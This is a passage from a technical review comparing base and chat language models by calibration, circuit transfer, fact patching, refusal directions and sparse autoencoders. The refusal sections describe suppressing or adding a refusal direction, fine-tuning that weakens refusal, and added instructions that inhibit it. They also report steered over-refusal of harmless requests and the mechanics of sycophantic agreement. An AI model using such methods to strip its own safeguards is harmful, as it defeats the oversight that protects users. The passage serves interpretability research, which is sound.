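Tuning also narrows the whole distribution. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. A branching factor of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. At 1.2, one token has about 95% of the probability and another has nearly all the rest.

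Yang and colleagues compared Llama models and found that tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and from as much as 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. They used the official chat templates for the chat models, so some of the reduction may come from the format. They also found that starting a base model's answer with a short phrase typical of a chat model narrows its later choices. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that a suitable opening brings the two models' predictions close together.

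Tuning does not reduce variety on every measure, though. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, had three pairs of base and chat models write five explanations for each multiple-choice answer. In every comparison, the chat model's explanations for the same question were more alike than the base model's. Variety within the explanations, measured by the share of distinct word pairs, went up in some cases and down in others.

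A narrower distribution makes several metrics less sensitive. Once a token has 99% of the probability, a component that supports it further can barely raise its probability or log probability. The remaining tokens may have probabilities below one in a million, as the 20th choice did in the Gemma 4 chat model. The logit difference between two such tokens is still an ordinary number, so a researcher can't tell from it that neither token would appear in practice.

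### More confidence without more accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 70% confidence should be correct 70% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table below gives the results of Proskurina and colleagues on MMLU. They rescaled the probabilities to cover only the answer options. Entropy here runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even spread.

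| Model pair | Accuracy, base → chat | Entropy over the options | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.430 → 0.131 | 4.4% → 21.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.680 → 0.328 | 1.2% → 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.608 → 0.457 | 0.5% → 5.9% |

The Qwen and Mistral chat models were no more accurate than their base models, but they were far more confident. Calibration also got worse for all three pairs on the other two benchmarks, sometimes only slightly.

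Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found the same pattern in free-form answers to trivia questions, for Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and every post-training stage of OLMo 2. They fed the chat model's answers to the base model and used the base model's probabilities as the measure of confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the calibration error from about 17% to 3%. However, the result depends on what calibration means. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies whether a model's uncertainty while generating text matches its prediction loss. By that standard, instruction tuning seems to increase the error in Llama 3 but reduce it in the other model families tested.

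When a dataset is scored by logit difference, comparing raw scores between a base model and its chat version can make higher confidence look like a stronger mechanism. If tuning multiplied every logit by 1.5, the order of the tokens would stay the same, but a difference of 2.64 would become 3.96. The faithfulness score for circuits would not change, because its numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor.

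One possible source of such a change is a small group of entropy neurons, which regulate confidence. These last-layer neurons have large output weights but barely raise any token's logit relative to the others. They act through layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. A more active entropy neuron can thus shrink all the logits together and flatten the distribution without changing which token is most likely. In GPT-2 Medium, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the three strongest of these neurons. Entropy fell by more than 3%, while prediction loss changed by 0.1%. Removing them had no measurable effect in versions of the model without layer normalization, which supports this account.

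Du and colleagues tested whether tuning changes entropy neurons. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and picked the ten with the most even effect across the vocabulary. In five comparisons across the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, the base model and its tuned version shared 8 to 10 of the ten neurons, and the shared neurons had nearly identical weight statistics. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

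The evidence rules out the simplest explanation, that tuning creates new entropy neurons or substantially changes the output weights of the old ones. But Du and colleagues compared only weights, not how active the neurons are. The same neuron could be less active on a chat model's prompts because it receives different input from earlier layers, and the model would then be more confident with the same output weights. Removing the shared neurons from both models and comparing the change in entropy would test this.

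## Circuits and stored facts tested with the same prompts in both models

A chat model may start its answer differently from its base model but still compute it with the same components. To test this, researchers identify the components that perform a task in the base model, run the same prompts through a tuned version, and check whether the same components perform the task there. In the tasks tested so far they mostly do, although the best-known studies used one fixed format that suited both models.

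### Which object is in which box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how models keep track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "The key is in Box F, the cup is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next token is " key", and picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time. Because the list names each object before its box and the last sentence names the box first, a model can't answer by finding the same words earlier in the prompt and copying what came next.

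They looked for the circuit in LLaMA 7B, a base model, using path patching. This is a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends along one route, such as from an attention head to the final logits. The replacement activations came from a second prompt with random objects, letters and question. The score for each route was the relative change in the probability of the right object:

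(p after patching − p before) / p before

Prakash and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, then the heads that most affected those, and so on. This gave 90 heads. They dropped those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72.

The circuit finds the object by its place in the list. Some heads compute the position of the right object, others pass that position to the last token, and a large group of heads uses it to attend to the object and copy it. Patching tests supported this account. When the researchers patched the position heads with activations from a prompt whose answer was third in the list, the model tended to output the third object in its own list.

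To measure faithfulness, they set every head outside the circuit to its average output and divided the remaining accuracy by the full model's accuracy. They then repeated the test in three tuned models, using the same 72 heads as in LLaMA.

| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, LLaMA's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | conversations shared by users | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
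| Goat 7B | arithmetic (small set of added weights) | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size had almost zero accuracy, so the result depends on these particular heads. Vicuna is the only chat model in the table, and both the dataset and the circuit carry over to it almost intact. But a ratio of accuracies doesn't show that the circuit and the full model get the same prompts right, and a score of 1.00 doesn't mean that the 72 heads are the only ones involved. Removing the 40 object-copying heads reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero but left the full LLaMA model right 19% of the time, so some heads outside the circuit can partly replace them.

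The arithmetic models reach 82% only with more heads. Prakash and colleagues ran a new search in Goat and found a circuit of 175 heads, including 54 of the 72 in LLaMA's circuit. They conclude that tuning added components. The difference in size is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because path patching has no natural cutoff and they started with 200 heads in Goat but only 90 in LLaMA. Goat's circuit also scored 77% when they ran it in LLaMA, compared with 66% for LLaMA's own circuit, so at least some of the extra heads were probably useful before tuning.

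To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues gave LLaMA and a tuned model the same prompt and copied the output of selected heads from the tuned model into LLaMA. The output of the object-copying heads was enough to raise LLaMA to the tuned model's accuracy, and the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. LLaMA could use activations that the tuned model had computed, so tuning must have left the way these heads encode information largely unchanged. The experiment used the two arithmetic models but not Vicuna, which had hardly improved on the task.

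### Where a fact affects the answer

Du and colleagues used their pairs of true and false statements to compare where information about a fact affects the answer in base and tuned models. The statements in each pair differ only in their subject, such as the city. Using causal tracing, a form of activation patching, they patched one activation at a time from the true statement into the false one and recorded the log ratio of "TRUE" to "FALSE". They did this for every layer and token, then averaged the results over all pairs. In the resulting maps, patching had a strong effect at the subject, the object (such as the country) and the last token.

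The maps of Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.981 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. These sets covered cities, number comparisons, Spanish translations and facts from post-training data. Correlations were similar for a version with only supervised tuning and for the chat version of Mistral 7B.

These correlations are better evidence that patching matters at the same locations in both models than that its effects are equally strong. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues rescaled each one to its own range, set values in the lower half of that range to zero and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1. So a chat model in which patching had half the effect everywhere would get the same map as its base model. The many zeros the maps share also tend to raise the correlation. In two of the seven sets, the maps for the chat and base versions of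 Llama still differed by 0.5 at some point, on a scale from 0 to 1.

(Du and colleagues call these places knowledge-storage locations. Patching changes activations, so strictly it shows where the model uses a fact while processing a prompt. The weights that hold the fact could be in earlier layers.)

Du and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extract 100 facts from the text used to tune the supervised version of Llama and write a false counterpart to each. The 55 usable pairs gave correlations of 0.998 for the chat version and 0.997 for the supervised version. This map is coarser because the statements vary in length, so the researchers had to merge the tokens into three groups. The examples they give are common knowledge, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which a base model would already have learned. The agreement is therefore unlikely to depend on using statements from outside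 the tuning data, but the test provides little evidence about facts that a model first learns in post-training.

### Patching facts from one model into the other

The two models could encode facts differently despite having similar maps, so Du and colleagues also patched activations between them. Patching the base model's activations into the tuned model almost always moved its answer toward "TRUE", as its own activations would. Patching in the other direction often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, but that post-training also develops new ones that the base model can't use.

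Transfer from base to chat is more useful than the reverse for someone with a dataset built on a base model. Du and colleagues suggest that a correction to an outdated fact could be developed on the base model and then applied to the chat model, though they did not test such an edit. The direction that separates true from false statements also transfers well, and probes from the base model score within five percentage points of the tuned models' own probes.

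Prakash and colleagues improved LLaMA with patches from tuned models, while Du and colleagues' patches from tuned to base models failed, but the two experiments differed in what they patched and in what the tuned models had learned. Prakash and colleagues copied the output of selected heads while both models processed the same prompt. Du and colleagues replaced the whole activation at one layer and token, including everything else the tuned model had computed there, and moved it from a true statement to a false one. Their tuned models had learned to follow instructions, while Goat and FLoat had learned arithmetic. Patching the selected heads from a chat model into its base would show which of these differences matters.

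### What a fixed format leaves untested

In both studies, the prompt format largely determined the model's next word. The four solved examples in Du and colleagues' prompts made "TRUE" or "FALSE" the obvious continuation. The box prompts end in "contains the", so little except an object can follow. These formats made answers easy to elicit and score. The agreement between base and tuned models is good evidence about how both continue such text. It is much weaker evidence about how they answer a user who asks whether Seattle is in France, because that answer comes after the chat template tokens and might begin with "No" or "Seattle".

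Du and colleagues also kept only statements that fit a token pattern, between a third and a half of each original set. Their pattern for cities requires a name of exactly three tokens, which probably excludes Paris and many other famous cities. They did not remove statements that a model judged wrongly, and this had a large effect in one case. On negated statements about Spanish words ("does not mean"), the supervised version of Mistral gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% even when the statement was false. The correlation between its map and the base model's was −0.08, compared with 0.99 for the same kind of statements without the negation.

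Du and colleagues explain that when a model already answers "TRUE", almost any patch appears to work, so the map no longer shows where the fact matters. This is a failure of elicitation, but someone who looked only at the correlation could easily take it for a complete reorganization of the model. (The two sets also had just 15 and 11 pairs.)

A faithful circuit doesn't guarantee that a model does the task well, either. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) looked for circuits before and after tuning on specific tasks, including addition and subtraction. Circuits with 5% of the connections between components were over 70% faithful in both the pretrained and the tuned models, although the models differed greatly in accuracy. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy as well as faithfulness when they compare a base model with its chat version.

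### The John-and-Mary circuit on changed prompts

Changing the prompts within a single model shows how much a circuit result can depend on their format. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added the sentence "Mary was happy." to the middle of the John-and-Mary item, so that both names occur twice. In another version, they added a further sentence so that Mary's name occurs three times. The known circuit in GPT-2 small works by detecting the repeated name and suppressing it, so it should fail on these prompts.

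| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the full model, which Nainani and colleagues traced to the way researchers test circuits. Researchers replace every connection outside the circuit with average activations, and in the original dataset the only repeated name was John. The heads that detect repetition therefore kept their input from the second "John" but lost it from the second "Mary", so the test itself marked "John" as the name to suppress.

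A base model's circuit could get a misleadingly high score in a chat model for the same reason, if the test keeps only the connections that mattered in the base model's original prompts. A ratio well above 1 is a warning sign. Goat's circuit had a ratio of 1.17 in LLaMA. Prakash and colleagues suspect this comes from removing heads that work against the right answer, but it could also be a side effect of the test.

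When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed prompts, they found the same 26 heads again. The new circuits kept the original's 110 connections and added 10 in one case and 20 in the other. This is much more stable than the results of Rai and colleagues, who found a separate circuit for each variant of their tasks. The methods differ a good deal. Nainani and colleagues searched by hand in one small model, starting from a known circuit, while Rai and colleagues used automatic methods in larger models. Rai and colleagues also caution that a circuit may do worse on a variant because the variant is harder for the model, and that some of their circuits don't explain even the prompts they came from. Circuits in larger models are probably more stable than Rai and colleagues found, but less stable than Nainani and colleagues found.

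### The John-and-Mary circuit after more training

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further and looked for the same circuit again. After three training passes through ordinary John-and-Mary sentences, the logit difference rose from about 3.5 to 11.6. The original circuit, run unchanged in the tuned model, accounted for all but 2.2 of this. The heads that joined the circuit had the same functions as the old ones.

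They then tried to damage the circuit by fine-tuning on corrupted sentences, which they call "toxic" fine-tuning although the text is harmless. In one dataset, a random name replaced the right answer. After three passes, "Mary" was still the most likely token in their example, with a logit of 21.7, but "Elizabeth" was close behind at 21.4. The heads that copy the right name had lost that ability. Checking only whether the top answer is right would have shown no change here, even though the mechanism was badly damaged.

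In another dataset, the right answer was the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Training on it for five passes moved the logit difference to −11.1, and the copying heads favored the repeated name. In both cases the damage was mostly confined to heads in the original circuit. Retraining on normal sentences restored the original mechanism, and the resulting circuits recovered 95% and 96% of the model's score.

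The result closest to ordinary chat tuning comes from a version of GPT-2 that other developers had tuned on instructions. Its logit difference was 5.39, and a circuit of about the usual size recovered 98% of that difference. Chhabra and colleagues searched for this circuit afresh, so the result shows that the instruction-tuned model has a compact circuit for the task, but not that the original list of heads still works unchanged. GPT-2 small is also a very weak chat model and received far less post-training than current chat models.

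### Same layers, different components

In recent comparisons of larger models, post-training often keeps a task in the same layers but changes which components matter most. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) listed the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks (naming capitals, subject-verb agreement and refusal) in Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B and their chat versions. The base and chat versions shared only 8.5% to 29% of the listed neurons, although these came from the same layers. The paper concludes that tuning replaces the circuit.

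That conclusion seems too strong. Two random lists of 200 neurons from the last three layers of Llama 3.2 1B, where most of the chat model's important neurons are, would share about two neurons, but the real lists shared between 17 and 39. A fixed cutoff also exaggerates change, because a neuron that falls from rank 195 to rank 205 counts as lost.

Large circuits, by contrast, can overlap substantially by chance. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on science questions, starting from the chat version rather than the true base model. The starting model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 attention heads. The new circuit included 68% of these heads after reinforcement learning and 52% after supervised tuning. But a random set the size of the supervised model's circuit, about 265 heads, would include 46% of the original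 ones, so the 52% overlap is barely above chance. For reinforcement learning, chance would give about 51%, so the 68% overlap is more meaningful. The model trained with reinforcement learning also had the larger KL divergence from the starting model, so its output changed more even though its circuit changed less.

There is less evidence for reasoning models. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports attention heads that belong to the circuits of post-trained Qwen models but not to the circuits of the earlier models they were trained from. Turning off five to ten of these heads tested whether the post-trained model needs them for reasoning tasks. This test can't show that the heads were inactive before post-training, since they may have been just below the cutoff for inclusion in the earlier models' circuits.

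Tigges and colleagues followed the John-and-Mary circuit through the pretraining of the Pythia models and found that different heads could take over a function while the overall algorithm stayed the same. They did not study post-training, but the same could happen there, so a different list of heads in the chat model would not necessarily mean a different algorithm.

Measuring each component's effect in both models is more informative than comparing two lists of components. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B on questions where the prompt also states an opinion about the answer. Heads that retrieve the answer had nearly the same effect in the base and chat models. The ten strongest heads that carry the stated opinion had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the chat model. Both sets of heads therefore existed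 before post-training, and only the second became much stronger. The comparison required a different opinion sentence from the main experiments, because "I believe the answer is" relies on a convention from post-training about who "I" refers to. It also used only questions that worked in both models.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) compared base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. The test prompts put a sentence about a slot machine, containing a high or low number, before a factual question with nine possible answers. In the control prompt, a string of X's replaced the number. In each model family, the important connections were in similar layers before and after tuning, but small circuits transferred less reliably between base and chat models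 than between high and low numbers within one model.

They also checked whether their score, the logit difference between the right answer and the irrelevant number, followed the model's actual estimates. For high numbers, the correlation between the two was 0.75 in the base version of Llama and 0.18 in the chat version. After tuning, the high number's average effect on the logit difference grew from 0.31 to 1.41, while its effect on the estimate fell from 4.2% to 2.3% of the range of answers. Post-training therefore made Llama more susceptible to high numbers as measured by the logit difference, but less susceptible as measured by its estimates.

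## Refusal datasets in base and chat models

The circuit tasks have a fixed answer, so a researcher can compare two tokens. Refusal datasets contain requests labeled harmful or harmless, and a researcher needs the model's whole reply to tell whether it refused. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a base model and its chat version should behave differently on such a dataset, but it is less clear whether the dataset measures the same thing in both.

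### How researchers build the dataset

The usual method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The paper took harmful requests from AdvBench and three similar collections, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a large set of ordinary instructions, such as a request for three benefits of yoga for physical health. It used 128 requests of each class to compute the refusal direction and 32 of each to choose the best version, then tested that version on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

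The refusal direction is a difference of means:

r(l, i) = mean of x(l, i) over harmful requests − mean of x(l, i) over harmless requests

Here x(l, i) is the residual stream activation at layer l and token position i. The length of r is the distance between the two means. Arditi and colleagues computed r at every layer for every template token after the request. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behavior least.

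To test whether a direction can cause refusals, researchers add it to the model's activations on harmless requests. After this change, Gemma 7B's chat version refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Researchers also suppress the direction to test whether the model's refusals depend on it.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses this recipe, with 450 requests each from AdvBench and Alpaca, and scales r to a length of one.

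Unlike the John-and-Mary pairs, the harmful and harmless requests in these datasets differ in topic, wording and source as well as in harm, and r includes every difference that survives averaging. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how much these extra differences can matter. They trained probes on chat models to separate AdvBench and HarmBench requests from ordinary ones, and scored them by how often they ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where chance is 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.998 on new requests from the same collections, between 0.83 and 0.96 on requests from other collections, and between 0.67 and 0.93 when the harmless requests were written to look harmful. Matching the requests by word count made no difference, so length can't explain the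 near-perfect scores.

### Two meanings of the label

The label "harmful" describes the request, but the "refusal direction" is named for the model's behavior. If a model refuses every harmful request and accepts every harmless one, the dataset can't separate harmfulness from refusal.

A simplified calculation shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a model's activation contains a component h whenever the request is harmful and a component f whenever the model is about to refuse. If the model refuses a share p of harmful requests and a share q of harmless ones, the difference of means is

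r = h + (p − q) f

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, measured these shares for three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless ones. The direction is therefore h + 0.87f in the average chat model and h + 0.45f in the average base model. The same requests, with the same labels, give a direction that contains about half as much refusal in the base model. (The sizes of h and f can also differ between models, so this describes only the effect of the labels.)

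Some chat models have the same problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, so p is at most 0.3. A refusal direction from this model could contain less refusal than one from an average base model.

There is good evidence that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish the two, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This shows that the two directions have different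 effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a natural way to start a refusal.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions. To measure harmfulness, they trained probes on what each part of a layer adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they compared the logits of a group of refusal words with those of a group of compliance words, much like a logit difference, and recorded how much each part of a layer changed this score. The probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models and did not systematically improve after post-training. But on harmful requests, the MLPs, which process each token separately, shifted the score further toward refusal in all 18 chat models than in their base versions.

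Weng and colleagues compared refusal words with 16 control vocabularies to test whether a chat model's MLPs simply push harder toward words of every kind. The MLPs in base models favored refusal words by a factor of 1.10, which rose to 4.20 after post-training. Most of the push toward refusal words also moved to the last quarter of the layers, so the best layer for a base model's refusal direction may be too early for its chat version.

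The comparison uses the chat template only for the chat models, but in six base-chat pairs tested with the same input at the same position, the push toward refusal was still stronger after post-training. The list of refusal words is a harder problem, because a base model's refusals don't count if it uses other words, which would make post-training seem to add more than it did.

Cao and colleagues found a similar separation in chat models that had lost some of their refusals. They trained eight chat models further on harmless data, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests was at least 10 percentage points higher than in the original model. At the last token of the request, probes from the original models, applied without retraining, had 97% to 113% of their original separation between harmful and harmless requests in every version. At the last template token,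 the median version with weakened refusal kept only 38% of the separation, compared with 87% for the other versions. These experiments start from chat models, so they are only indirect evidence about base models, but they show that a low refusal rate is poor evidence that a model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Measuring refusal in a base model

Kissane and colleagues gave 100 JailbreakBench requests to the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, using the prompt formats described earlier for each. The models refused harmful requests 16 times as often as harmless ones, so they weren't refusing at random.

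The 48% average is much less reliable than the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Du and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 21% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and Pythia's rate depended heavily on whether the prompt described a helpful assistant. Kissane and colleagues themselves advise against relying heavily on the exact rates.

Some of the refusals in Qwen and Gemma may come from chatbot transcripts or instruction data in pretraining. This is much less likely for LLaMA 1, whose web text dates from before ChatGPT's release, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Many of its refusals were short and blunt, while those of Vicuna, its chat version, came with long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues added LLaMA 1's own refusal direction, the model often said it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, which they call "incompetent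 refusals". LLaMA 1 also sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its weaker general ability could explain part of the difference.

These replies are hard to score. Kissane and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and they expected this method to miss some refusals, especially in base models. The table shows how a similar list, used by Du and colleagues, classifies four invented replies to a harmful request.

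| Reply | Score from the phrase list | Better description |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refusal |
| "That would be illegal." | No refusal | Refusal |
| "I don't understand the question." | Refusal | Possibly a lack of ability |
| The request repeated word for word | No refusal | Neither refusal nor help |

A phrase list catches most refusals from chat models because they have learned stock openings, which base models lack. The list therefore probably underestimates refusal more in the base model, which makes the effect of post-training look too large. It can also overcount refusals, since "I don't" at the start of a reply counts as one even if an answer follows. Arditi and colleagues counted a phrase anywhere in the reply, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the two later studies.

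Arditi and colleagues added a second score, in which another language model judges whether the reply contains harmful content. This score catches replies that apologize and then comply, but it would usually count a base model's nonsense as safe.

Cao and colleagues had two language models sort replies into refusal, deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. These categories suit base models better than a choice between "refused" and "complied", because a base model may just repeat the instruction. The two judge models agreed on whether a reply complied in 98.7% of cases for models trained with a small set of added weights, and in 93.3% for models with all weights retrained, whose replies were less fluent. Agreement could well be lower for a base model's replies, and no human checked the labels.

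### Moving the direction between models

Kissane and colleagues computed refusal directions from both the base and the chat models and added each to the base models. With either direction added, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests and also began to refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, causal tests showed that the base models' own refusals depended on the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat tuning had strengthened a mechanism these two base models already had.

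The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. Adding either direction produced refusals, but the causal tests did not find a single direction that the base model's refusals depended on. Vicuna's refusals depended on the direction from its own activations, but not on the one from LLaMA 1.

Du and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that post-training changes the refusal direction and the base model's direction has little effect in the chat model. They used the same Qwen and Gemma models and added Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of 100 harmless requests that each tuned model refused.

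| Tuned model | No direction added | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The results are compatible because the studies mostly moved the direction between models in opposite ways. Kissane and colleagues put chat models' directions into base models (backward transfer), and Du and colleagues put base models' directions into tuned models (forward transfer). Du and colleagues also call backward transfer effective, but they cite Kissane and colleagues for this and report no backward test of their own. The one forward test that Kissane and colleagues describe, from LLaMA 1 to Vicuna, also failed.

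The formula for r suggests one reason for the asymmetry. A chat model's direction contains a large refusal component, which a base model can already turn into refusals. A base model's direction contains a smaller refusal component and more of whatever else separates the two sets of requests. This can't be the whole explanation, since adding a harmfulness direction also makes chat models refuse.

Base-model directions may fail in chat models partly because of how the researchers computed and applied them. In Llama 3.1, Du and colleagues chose the fourth token from the end for the base model's direction and the last token for the chat model's. In the base model's short format, the fourth token from the end is at or near the end of the request, where chat models represent harmfulness rather than refusal. The two Llama directions could therefore have very low similarity partly because one may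 represent harmfulness and the other refusal. Llama's base direction also had almost no effect in the causal test on the base model itself, so its failure in the chat model is weak evidence that post-training changed anything.

The length of the direction also matters. Kissane and colleagues tuned how strongly they added it, while Du and colleagues added it at its original length. A base direction could point the right way but be too short to cause many refusals, which looks likely for Qwen. In the suppression test, which depends only on where a direction points, Qwen's base direction worked almost as well in the chat model as the chat model's own. Partial success therefore seems a fairer description of Qwen's forward transfer than failure, which is how Du and colleagues count it.

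The Qwen pair also has the closest match in format. The same template tokens follow the request in both models, and both directions come from the same layer and position. Gemma's directions also came from matching layers and positions, but the text just before the answer differed, and its base direction failed in both tests. Differences in format may therefore explain some of the failures, although a single small model can't establish this. Gemma remains the best evidence that post-training can change the direction itself.

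The supervised version of Llama is the exception in the table. With the base direction, it refused 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised tuning makes a model prone to refuse and that the preference training of the Instruct version later reduced this tendency. But another developer tuned the supervised model from the Llama base model, so it is not an earlier stage of Llama 3.1 Instruct. Differences in the two models' tuning data could explain the result equally well.

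The direction separating true from false statements transferred much better, possibly because the truth of a statement about Paris doesn't depend on what the model does, so the label means the same thing for both models.

### More than one kind of refusal

LLaMA 1's refusal direction may represent a different kind of refusal, since the model claims not to understand requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 sets of requests that a model should decline or that models often decline by mistake. Some were harmful, some lacked necessary information, and others asked for something a language model can't do. They computed a direction for each set in three chat models and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

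In Gemma 2 9B's chat version, pairs of directions typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to 0. Directions from the safety sets were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities. This fits the finding in *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of harm.

Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength of the added direction, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. In their main results, however, most of the directions made the models refuse almost everything, so differences in refusal rates would be hard to see. The wording of the refusals did differ, with directions from incomplete requests producing short statements of confusion and those from safety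 datasets producing warnings about harm or the law.

This suggests that LLaMA 1's direction could be closer to the direction for confusion or inability than to the safety direction of its chat version, Vicuna. Nobody has tested this, and Joad and colleagues make no claims about base models. Comparing LLaMA 1's direction with directions from several kinds of request would be more informative than comparing it with Vicuna's safety direction alone. It would also show why a phrase-based refusal score can mislead, since the score counts a safety refusal and a statement of confusion the same way.

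Even within chat models, differences between kinds of refusal may come from the training recipe. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) notes that chat models learn to decline unsafe requests and questions they can't answer at different stages and from different data. To control for this, the researchers trained three chat models on both kinds of refusal with one procedure. Safety training followed by knowledge training could still make a model reluctant to answer in general, so they mainly used the reverse order. Training order could therefore give two chat models different refusal directions even if they share a base model, and a result from comparing the base model with one may not hold for the other.

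The rest of the prompt can also change the refusal direction. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) reports that several types of chat model refuse harmful requests less often when neutral instructions are added. It also reports evidence that these instructions shift the geometry of refusal in Qwen3 1.7B. In that model, a refusal vector computed from prompts without such instructions was not enough to restore refusal when they were present, but some vectors related to instructions rather than refusal did restore it.

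Most refusal datasets consist of bare requests, but people often add instructions about length, tone or format, and many applications put a system prompt before every message. A refusal direction derived from bare requests may therefore cover only some of the ways a chat model is used, even when the direction comes from that model.

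## Reusing sparse autoencoders and their training text on the chat model

Finding a refusal direction takes a few hundred labeled requests. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labeled data, but training one can take activations from hundreds of millions of tokens of text. To avoid repeating this, researchers would like to train an SAE once on a base model and reuse it on the chat models built from it. For that to work, the SAE's dictionary must still describe the chat model's activations, and the labels that researchers gave its latents must still be right. The dictionary usually carries over well, except in the last layer, but it is much less certain that the labels do.

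### How an SAE works

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common form of SAE:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation, z holds one value for each latent, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training sets the matrices W and vectors b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². TopK keeps the k largest values in z and sets the rest to zero. Other SAEs have no fixed k and instead penalize active latents or zero any latent below its own minimum value.

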